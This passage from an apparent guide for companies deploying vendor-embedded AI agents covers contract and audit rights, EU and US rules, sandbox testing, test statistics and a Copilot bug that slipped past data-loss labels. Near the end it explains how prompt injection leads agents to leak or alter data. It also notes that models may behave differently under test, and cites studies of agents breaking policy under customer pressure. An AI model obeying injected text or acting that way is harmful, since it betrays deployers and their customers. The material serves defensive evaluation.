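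The clause requires Salesforce to notify customers only about new companies. If OpenAI is already on the list of subprocessors, the clause doesn't require Salesforce to tell customers when it replaces one OpenAI model with another, even though that may affect an agent's stability more than a change of supplier would.

Incident notices have a similar gap. Salesforce promises to notify customers "without undue delay" once it becomes aware that someone has unlawfully or accidentally destroyed, lost, altered, disclosed or gained access to their data. An agent that offers an unauthorised discount would probably not trigger that promise. The promise also excludes incidents caused by the customer or its users, and the cause may be hard to establish when an agent is involved. If an agent emails a price list to the wrong company after following an employee's ambiguous instruction, Salesforce could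 argue that the customer caused the disclosure. A deployer that wants notice of the agent's own failures needs a clause defining them, for example as actions taken without a required approval.

Microsoft's terms show how a right to refuse a feature can work. The April 2025 *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum* (Microsoft, 2025) fixes the data protection terms from the time a customer buys or renews a subscription until the subscription ends. However, Microsoft may add terms for new features, and embedded agents often arrive as new features. If the added terms are materially worse for the customer, Microsoft must let the customer decline the feature and keep the functions it already had.

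This promise protects customers only against worse terms, so the software can still behave worse under the existing ones. If Microsoft adds an agent under those terms, the promise does not oblige it to ask before switching the agent on, and Copilot Cowork's early-access release was on by default. Customers can also miss a notice, which Microsoft may give by email, through a service's portal or on a web page. The notice takes effect on the day Microsoft makes it available, whether or not anyone has read it. A deployer should therefore assign somebody to check these places and, before signing, find out whether an administrator can turn off each agent separately.

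The remaining two rights depend more on the product than on the data protection terms. None of the main clauses in Salesforce's addendum entitles a customer to an agent's logs. Salesforce describes audit trails as a feature of the Einstein Trust Layer, the privacy and security controls within which Agentforce runs. Unless the contract specifies what the log records and how long the customer can access it, the vendor may be free to change either.

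Microsoft's published rules let customers run security tests on their own tenants without asking first, as long as they don't affect other customers' data or disrupt the service. But permission to test a cloud service may not cover sending an agent hundreds of malicious instructions, which could look like abuse to the vendor or break the model developer's usage policy. It is safer to get written permission that mentions prompt injection.

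### Stronger rights for financial firms

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA covers digital services that firms buy on a continuing basis, so it applies to an agent inside a software subscription even though the law isn't about AI.

Article 30 requires every contract to clearly describe the service and any subcontracting, state where the supplier processes data, and set out grounds for termination. The contract must also require the supplier to help after an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance.

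A contract must meet further requirements if it supports a critical or important function, broadly one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. It must give the firm, an auditor the firm appoints and the firm's regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and its other terms must not restrict those rights. The supplier must also give notice of developments that might materially affect its service, and cooperate in threat-led penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that regulators require of some firms.

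Deployers in finance should classify each agent by the work it does, and reclassify it when they give it new work, because using AI does not by itself make an agent critical. If a bank's agent decides which customer payments to hold for checks, the bank would probably have to treat the service as supporting a critical function, since an error could stop thousands of payments. For an agent from the same vendor that drafts marketing emails, the bank may get only the basic terms.

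Regulators can also examine the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities designated 19 technology companies, including Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, as critical to the financial sector. The designation lets the authorities demand information and carry out inspections, powers that no single customer would have.

### Vendors' objections and pooled audits

Vendors' best argument against individual audits is that they need to protect other customers. On a shared service, one customer's auditor may inspect systems that also hold a competitor's records. DORA addresses this by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights.

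Cost is also a fair objection to customer audits. If just 1% of a vendor's 10,000 customers audited it each year, the vendor would host about two audits a week, and most of the auditors would ask for the same documents.

Vendors also want to protect trade secrets, which for an agent may include its instructions and the filters around the model. A June 2026 draft of US government purchasing terms exempted trade secrets from the documentation vendors would have to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This objection is weaker than the other two when the inspector is an independent auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Salesforce already allows such auditors. The customer should settle in advance what the auditor may report back, since it would learn little more from a bare "pass" than from a certificate.

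In a pooled audit, several customers inspect a vendor together and share the cost and the results. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, which sets out the European Commission's detailed rules under DORA, explicitly allows this. It also allows firms to use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions they may not rely on these alone over time. European financial institutions have carried out pooled audits of Google's and Amazon's cloud services through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

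Pooling resolves most of the cost objection and some of the concern about other customers, since the vendor deals with one team under one set of rules. It would suit what all customers share, such as the agent's harness and how the vendor approves updates and stores prompts. It would not show how the agent behaves with one customer's permissions, instructions and data. Firms outside finance could set up similar groups, perhaps through a trade association, but they have no equivalent of DORA to get the vendor to negotiate.

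### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU AI Act entitles deployers in every industry to certain information, but only about high-risk systems, and the duties to provide it do not apply yet. The Act divides responsibility between "providers" and "deployers", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users. For an embedded agent, the software vendor is normally the provider of the AI system. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

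An agent can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. This will rarely apply to office software. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

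Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on its intended purpose, not on how advanced or autonomous it is. An agent in a personnel system that ranks job applicants is very likely high-risk, while one that turns emails into furniture quotes is not high-risk on that ground. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the post applied for. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The vendor makes this assessment and must document it. It must show the document to the authorities on request, but does not have to show it to customers.

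For a high-risk agent, the Act divides the main duties as follows.

| Subject | The vendor, as provider | The deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 26) | Supplies instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs | Uses the agent according to the instructions |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Designs the agent so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
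| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Builds in automatic recording of events and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems in use (Article 26) | Receives the deployer's reports | Monitors the agent, and suspends its use and informs the vendor if it may present a serious risk |

Article 13 could be the most useful of these for a buyer because it requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy users can expect and the metrics behind it. Microsoft's card for Copilot Cowork describes its measures but gives no scores. Under Article 13, a vendor of a high-risk agent would have to disclose more than that, at least to its customers.

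The Act requires each party to keep only the logs under its control, and the vendor usually controls the most detailed ones. The deployer has no general right under the Act to copies of these. Article 12 also does not specify exactly what the agent must record or, as Zhao and colleagues point out, which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved every external email. They advise buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. The answers belong in the contract, though they do not establish whether the records are complete.

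A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. A company might do this by using a general office agent to score job applicants. The original vendor would normally have to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the company would still have to document the accuracy and robustness of an agent whose construction it cannot examine. Before using an agent on applicants, staff or borrowers, a deployer should check which uses the vendor has ruled out.

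Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. As of December 2026, a deployer can cite these articles as a model for the contract terms it wants but cannot yet enforce them.

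Even when the duties apply, they won't give deployers a right to inspect a vendor. The authorities that supervise the market can demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. A deployer gets the instructions for use, and anything more depends on its contract or on an authority deciding to investigate.

### US federal purchasing terms

The US government has recently adopted terms that come much closer to what a deployer of agents needs. In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, issued the final text of a clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from the existing rules, and its terms may still change in the formal rulemaking that will follow. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that GSA planned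 to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing contracts that agencies buy from.

GSA's June 2026 draft made exceptions for language models embedded in commercial products, according to a summary by Pub K Group. The final clause expressly covers agentic systems and document or productivity tools that use a language model, provided the model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. It does not apply if an agency buys an accounting suite but does not require or use the language-model feature, and no government data goes through it.

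*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes government agencies' contract rights that a private buyer might copy. Before a vendor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old model is still running. This access must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can run the same test cases on both models and object before the change.

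The vendor must also report some harmful changes, even when the model keeps its name. If it finds that a material change has degraded the system's performance or truthfulness, or weakened its safeguards, it has seven calendar days to tell the agency what changed, why, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. Zava notes that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the rule doesn't give the agency advance warning. A vendor that does little testing could also take a long time to identify a harmful change.

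The agency therefore has the right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. These tests cover the whole agent, not just the model. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problems.

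For agents, the vendor must provide a summary showing recorded intermediate actions, which model handled what, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to get this summary through a documented interface. The clause covers only functions that the system performs and records, and it states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a required capability does not exist when the agency signs the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava advises retrieving one summary during a pilot to see what is missing, which would take a deployer very little effort.

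Much of the clause depends on phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts", and there has been little time to see how vendors meet them. A private company lacks the government's buying power, but it can still ask for the same terms. A vendor that has already built an evaluation window or a log interface for federal agencies will find it harder to argue that other customers' requests for one are impractical.

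### What an inspection is worth when the vendor cannot see inside the model

A deployer holds all these rights against the vendor, which cannot grant access it does not have. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models. A vendor that uses another company's model through an online interface sends text and gets text back. It doesn't have the training data or the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour.

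An auditor inspecting such a vendor could still read the agent's instructions, see which model version handled a request, examine the filters, compare the change records with the dates of failures, and check what the vendor's contract allows the model developer to do with customers' data. These checks would provide good evidence on data handling, on the vendor's side of permission limits and traceability, and on how the vendor manages updates. They would provide almost no evidence on whether the model behaves differently under test or could misbehave in ways nobody has yet triggered. The vendor's own staff could not find that out by looking at their systems either.

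Inspecting a vendor's suppliers is harder. Salesforce limits on-site audits to facilities that it or its affiliates operate. It will share audit reports about its subprocessors only as far as it is allowed to, and the subprocessor may require a separate confidentiality agreement. Even full access to the outside developers whose models Agentforce uses might reveal less than a deployer hopes. Salesforce has a "zero data retention" policy with them, so they should not be keeping customers' prompts. This helps confidentiality, but after an incident, evidence of what the model received has to come from Salesforce or the customer's own records.

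GSA's June draft would have bound the whole supply chain, including model developers with no part in the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the resulting obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Will reports that Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

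Nvidia's principle is sensible for confidentiality, since a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it. It works less well for behaviour, because the model has the same weaknesses wherever it runs. If a vendor hosts a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer that trained it may have no obligations to the agency under the clause, although it knows most about how the model came to behave as it does. However, the vendor holds the model's parameters and could let a specialist examine them, which it could not do if it used the model through an online interface.

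The EU AI Act fills a small part of the gap. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source models, to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. This right belongs to the vendor and doesn't include access to the model's internals. A deployer can ask the vendor to share the documentation, subject to the developer's confidentiality terms.

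The model developer also decides when a model retires. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which Zava counts as 61 days' notice. If a software vendor needs 45 of those days to adapt its agent to a new model, its customers have 16 left for their own tests. The GSA clause allows for retirements that another company controls. The vendor must then pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available, which may leave the agency with less than 30 days. Zava suggests asking to see the developer's original notice alongside the vendor's migration plan. Before signing, a deployer could also ask what notice, documents and audit rights the vendor has obtained from the model developer, since the vendor cannot promise more than it has obtained.

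## What a deployer's own tests can measure

A deployer can learn a good deal by giving the agent work and checking the results, without the vendor's documents or cooperation. These tests are usually the best evidence of task reliability it will get, because nobody else tests the agent on the deployer's own products, customers and settings. Tests can also check permission limits and parts of data handling. They provide much weaker evidence about rare failures, and a good result can become outdated even if the deployer changes nothing.

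### Trying the agent in a sandbox

Suppose a furniture wholesaler wants to try an agent that turns customers' emails into quotes, as Microsoft's Sales Order Agent does. The wholesaler starts with a sandbox, a separate copy of the software environment where staff can test the agent without affecting live data. The copy needs its own mailbox, and somebody has to make sure the agent's replies cannot reach real customers. Salesforce warns that tests can modify customer records and advises running its testing tools only in a sandbox.

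Old customer emails, with names and addresses changed, make better test records than invented ones because customers write things testers wouldn't think of, such as "same as last time but in oak". If the emails are a random sample of last year's orders, the share that the agent handles correctly estimates how well it would do in live work. The wholesaler will also want some difficult cases, such as an order for a discontinued table or two customers with almost the same name. These belong in a separate set because mixing them in would make the agent look worse at ordinary work than it is.

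The wholesaler should write down what counts as success before it runs anything, so that nobody is tempted to accept a near miss. Microsoft recommends rules that each check a single thing and have a yes-or-no answer. In its example, an employee asks about holiday allowance, and the agent's response must contain "15 days", cite the right policy and include no other employee's data. For a lodge that wants two tables and eight chairs by 2 March, the rules might be that:

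- the quote is on the lodge's account
- it lists two tables and eight chairs under the right product codes
- the delivery date is 2 March
- the prices match the current list, with no discount
- no other record in the database has changed

Most of these rules concern the state of the database, which is easier to judge than wording. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that an agent can give different but equally acceptable responses to the same request, so two good replies to the lodge might not share a sentence. It also helps to decide in advance which failures matter most. A wrong delivery date is a nuisance if staff review every quote, but one quote showing another customer's negotiated prices may justify stopping the launch.

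Testers should run some tests from accounts with different permissions. For example, the wholesaler may let a sales manager, but not a temporary employee, see what it pays for its furniture. A tester signed in as the temporary employee can ask the agent for a table's purchase cost, and then for its profit margin, which would reveal the cost indirectly.

Each test needs several runs, because the same email can lead to different answers and actions, and a tester can't tell from one run whether a fault is a fluke or happens regularly. Huo and colleagues compare this variation with "flaky" tests in conventional software, which pass one day and fail the next with nothing changed.

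The agent's reply doesn't show everything the agent did. The agent can write "your quote is attached" when the quote lists the wrong chairs, or produce a correct quote after overwriting the lodge's address. After each run, the tester should compare the database with a copy from before the run, check the test mailbox's sent items and read the record of the agent's steps, if the vendor provides one. Huo and colleagues call that sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results a trajectory, and note that many failures are visible only there.

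Testers often forget to check what an agent does when something fails. If the stock system doesn't respond, the agent might wait, tell the customer there is a delay, or quote furniture the wholesaler doesn't have. Huo and colleagues cite research showing that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. They found no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of agent tests is complete, so the wholesaler has to use its own judgment.

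Deployers should record every result with the date, the agent's settings and, if the vendor discloses it, the model version. Without these details, nobody will know later which agent the results describe.

### Test tools in Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Vendors now supply tools that automate much of this work, such as Agent Evaluation, which Microsoft made generally available in Copilot Studio on 31 March 2026. Each test case is a question or a whole conversation, with an optional expected answer, and a test set holds up to 100 cases, according to Inogic's *Automate Testing with Copilot Agent Evaluation* (2026). Testers can write the cases, import them or base them on past conversations with the agent. AI can also generate 10 questions from the agent's description, or up to 100 from its topics or the documents it draws on, according to Gilboa's *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio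 is now generally available* (2026). Generated questions save time but are less likely than real emails to contain a customer's odd abbreviations.

The tester chooses a user profile, and the agent runs under that identity with the connectors it would use in production. This makes the test realistic, but some actions may actually take effect, so testers should find out which ones will before they ask an agent to send or delete something.

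After a run, the tester sees whether each case passed or failed, why, and which sources and tools the agent used. An activity map shows the agent's inputs, decisions and outputs in order. Microsoft's *Run tests and view results* also describes a comparison of two runs, with arrows marking the cases that improved or got worse. Results stay available for 89 days. Testers can export them to a file, but the activity map isn't listed among the file's contents, so a deployer that wants to keep the agent's steps should save them separately.

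Salesforce's *Test Agentforce in 5 steps* lists four parts of an Agentforce test case: the input, the topics the agent should select, the actions it should take, and the desired outcome in plain language. Salesforce's *Agentforce Testing Center* describes how the testing tool compares the expected topics, actions and outcome with what the agent did. Checking actions can catch an agent that gives a plausible answer about a customer without looking up the customer's record. Tests use paid credits, as live work does, even in a sandbox.

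Both tools are mainly useful for agents that customers build or configure on the vendor's platform. With a ready-made agent, the deployer may have to send the test emails and check the results itself.

Ordinary code can decide whether an answer passes by checking for an exact match or a keyword. To grade "general quality", Microsoft uses a language model, which checks, among other things, whether the answer is relevant and whether the source material supports it. In the extreme case, the vendor supplies one model to write the questions, another to answer them and a third to mark the answers.

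*Who evaluates the evaluators?* describes how Microsoft tests its graders. The company's data scientists generate good answers, damage some in known ways, and measure how often a grader flags the damaged answers and accepts the others. The method is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't publish either rate. A deployer can do a rough version by marking 50 answers by hand and comparing its marks with the grader's. It can also add cases with a deliberately wrong expected answer, which a grader that compares the agent's answer with the expected one should mark as failed.

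Microsoft says that the tool measures correctness and performance, not safety, and that an agent could pass every test and still give an inappropriate answer. It plans to add larger test sets and records of the agent's reasoning, though it describes these only briefly. They would be more useful for finding faults than for proving there are none.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

Suppose the wholesaler runs 300 tests and the agent never sends a quote to the wrong customer. It might still do so occasionally in live work. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and to treat that rate as the upper limit:

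(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen tests the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table applies the limit to an agent that takes 50,000 actions a year.

| Independent tests, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in 50,000 actions |
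|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 4,750 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,480 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |

The agent's true failure rate may well be far below the limit, but 300 tests without a failure can't show that. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 actions takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 300 full test sets in Copilot Studio. A computer might run those in a day or two, but writing 30,000 different emails and working out the right response to each is harder. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of good answers would also raise about 300 false alarms, alongside perhaps three real failures. If the grader misses failures, the calculated upper limit on the failure rate is too low. With a grader that catches 80% of failures, 300 clean results allow a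 true rate of about 1.2%, not 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the wholesaler wrote only 30 emails and ran each of them 10 times, the 300 runs would provide less information than 300 different emails, because an agent that handles an email correctly once will probably do so again. How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two runs of the same email are no more alike than runs of different emails, and 1 if every run of an email has the same outcome. A standard approximation of the equivalent number of independent tests is the number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per email.

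With 10 runs per email and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then count as about 55 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If the correlation is 1, they count as only 30 tests. Calculating the correlation requires some failures, so the wholesaler can't do it from results that contain none. It has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests in which the agent failed.

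Repeated runs are still the right way to measure consistency. If every run has the same chance of failure, an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right (0.9⁸ = 0.43). But an agent that always handles nine kinds of order correctly and always fails on the tenth can also average 90%. That agent is much easier to manage, because staff can take over the tenth kind. Running each kind of order several times would show which kind of agent the wholesaler has.

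Testing the agent alone is seldom practical for failures that must be extremely rare. A limit in ordinary code often works better. The wholesaler's mail system could block any quote sent to an address not registered to the customer named on the quote. Staff could test that rule with far fewer cases, because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

### How pass rates mislead

Some of the passes and failures may also be wrong, however many tests there are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using τ-Bench Airline, a public set of 50 customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs and scores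 of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The main measure was pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If an agent passed nine out of ten runs of a task, its pass^5 on that task would be only 50%, because half of the possible sets of five runs include the failed one.

The researchers began with tasks that almost no agent passed, particularly those where the more capable agents did relatively badly. They used two language models to assess from the logs whether the failed runs should have passed, then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, including a tool for cabin upgrades that changed only the price. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8%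 to 40.0%.

The agents had thus scored almost nothing on the faulty half, so the original average reflected the benchmark's faults as much as the agents' abilities. The search started from tasks that agents failed, though, so it probably missed some that were faulty because they were too easy.

A deployer's own tests can easily have the same faults. If the wholesaler's expected answer includes a chair it no longer sells, an agent that correctly offers the replacement will fail every time. The wholesaler may then reject a good agent on its score alone unless somebody reads the logs of the failed runs, which usually reveals the mistake quickly.

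Language models can help with the reading, but people need to check their work. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty and wrongly flagged 12 others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. People also disagree with one another. A team at Amazon had separately examined the same 50 tasks and reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them.

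Successful runs can hide problems as well. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, and counted how often the agent gave in with an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are a small sample, and both models are old. Still, a company choosing between them on pass rates alone would have missed this difference, which could cost it money.

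Tests of other business tasks have found similar gaps. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, in which web agents managed code repositories and carried out e-commerce operations under a written policy. The agents broke that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. In another evaluation they cite, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. The studies still show why the rules for a test should cover how the agent reached its result.

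Reading logs takes a lot of time, since a long task can produce hundreds of pages, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This seems right for a small deployer, particularly if it reads all the failures and a random sample of the passes. For rare, severe problems, such as deleted records, they advise searching broadly, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms.

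The deployer also needs logs detailed enough for staff to work out why the agent made a mistake. The Sales Order Agent's timeline of key steps might show that the agent picked the wrong chair, but staff may not be able to tell why without the text that went into the model.

### From the sandbox to live work

A sandbox never exactly matches the live system. The wholesaler may have added 200 products since it copied its product list into the sandbox in March. Its test accounts may have wider permissions than real staff have, or an administrator may have turned off a mail filter to make testing easier. The right customer is much easier to find in a sandbox with 300 customers than in a live system with 40,000. The model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, and a deployer cannot rule this out with tests of this kind.

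People also use an agent differently from the way its testers did. Microsoft warns agent builders that colleagues will phrase questions differently, hold longer conversations and bring up unusual cases.

A pilot on live orders, with every approval switched on, deals with much of this. Reviewers have to correct the agent's drafts anyway, and their corrections can be used to estimate how often it makes errors on real orders. If they correct errors in 12 of the first 200 quotes, the estimated error rate is 6%. This misses any errors the reviewers overlooked, so a second person should recheck a sample of the quotes they approved.

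Testers can also mistakenly test the model alone, and their results then have the same weakness as a model card. This mistake is easy to make because developers often offer a model both in a finished product and through a programming interface, which is convenient for sending thousands of questions.

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, there was a dispute over which of the two a test had used. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the test, which put common voter questions to seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled voters into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third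 of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that Anthropic objected to the method. Part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

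Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The organisers of an earlier election test acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as chatbots' web versions (Los Angeles Times, *AI doesn't have all the answers*, 2024). But this doesn't show that the answers differed in 2026, or by how much, and the non-profit's reply addresses that point. The strength of the reply depends on whether the testers put the same questions to both versions at about the same time, and on how many they asked. With only 30 answers from each version, for example, the difference between error rates of 33% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

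A deployer can test the product its staff will use, with the same type of account and the same settings. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) took this approach, running voters' questions through the products themselves under different account conditions.

### Repeating tests after the agent goes live

Test results go out of date, even when they come from the right product under the right settings. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes how an agent can get worse even if its users change nothing. The vendor may update the model, a search index may go stale, a connected service may change its data format, or a permission may expire. The agent may go on producing answers, which makes the problem hard to notice. In one example, staff in the legal department of a major aerospace company had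 built an agent, and nobody could answer when asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly.

One paper proposes a short list of conditions to check on a schedule. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the checks are whether it can reach its sources, whether typical questions return current material, whether its tools work, whether its output has the required fields, and whether someone is responsible for it. A prototype gave suitable verdicts in all six test scenarios. The researchers had written both the scenarios and the expected findings, so the test shows that the idea is workable but not how many real faults it would catch.

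The prototype also marks a property as unknown or "not externally verifiable" when it has no evidence, instead of assuming there is no problem. Deployers could do the same at no cost. If the wholesaler can't see which model is running, it should record the model as unknown.

The simplest check is to rerun the original tests every month and whenever the vendor gives notice of a change. A small drop in the total, such as from 95 passes in 100 cases before an update to 90 afterwards, could easily be chance. Comparing individual cases over several runs is more informative. A case that passed five times before the update and failed five times afterwards almost certainly reflects a real change, while one that was already switching between pass and fail probably doesn't.

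### Planted messages and Copilot fault CW1226324

Some checks are simple enough to run every day, and one of them could have caught a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026.

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails and files as, for example, "Confidential", and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails anyway, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's advisory CW1226324 of 3 February attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

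Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is relevant to permission limits, but the policy was meant to keep labelled material out of AI processing altogether. Outsiders can't judge how serious the failure was, because TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices didn't include when the defect began or how many customers and emails it affected.

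An Office365ITPros article describes a simple test. Its author sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny" with the Confidential label, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. The fix had already reached the author's tenant, so the test showed the policy working. The fault had affected that tenant earlier, but the author, who writes about Microsoft 365 professionally, learned of it only from a reader's comment.

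A deployer could automate this test by placing labelled messages in the Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts and any other folder that matters, each with its own invented project name and secret codeword. Every day, a script would use a test account to ask Copilot about each project and raise an alarm if an answer contained a codeword. Ordinary code can search for the codewords, so the test doesn't need a language model to grade the answers. It does need one unlabelled message that Copilot is supposed to find, because otherwise a broken search would look like a pass. The deployer should also decide whether merely revealing that a confidential message exists, as Copilot did with Project Bunny, counts as a failure.

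The choice of folders would have mattered most in this case. A test with a single message in the Inbox would probably have passed every day while the fault was active. Test messages in Sent Items and Drafts would probably have raised an alarm on the first day the fault reached the tenant, provided the fault let labelled items through consistently. Even an alarm on 21 January would have come 13 days before Microsoft's advisory, giving the deployer time to switch off Copilot Chat for staff who handle confidential mail.

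The same test would be much slower to catch an intermittent fault. If Copilot revealed a labelled message in one of every thousand requests, a test with four requests a day would take about eight months, on average, to detect the fault.

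## What attack tests and outside security research reveal

A failure rate measured on ordinary work shows how often an agent fails with ordinary customers, who run into a weakness only by accident. An attacker who wants another customer's prices can keep emailing the wholesaler's agent until one email works, then reuse it. After that, the average failure rate over all emails is almost useless for predicting how the agent will respond to the attacker.

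An attacker who can subscribe to the same product can also practise attacks in their own tenant, where the wholesaler's staff will never see the failed attempts. An input that works there may well work against other customers with similar settings.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the vendor's instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email together as text. Developers train models to give these different weight, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will. An accounting program can store the words "cancel this invoice" in a comments field without cancelling anything, because its code doesn't treat comments as commands. An agent may read the same comment to decide what to do next, so it could act on those words.

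An agent is most exposed when it has access to private data, reads text from people the deployer doesn't trust, and can send data out. An attacker can then put an instruction in the text that makes the agent send them private data. If the agent can't send data out, stealing information becomes much harder, but an injected instruction can still do harm inside the organisation, for example by changing a record.

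Microsoft's Sales Order Agent has all three features, although the default staff reviews leave the outgoing route only partly open.

### Two large attack competitions

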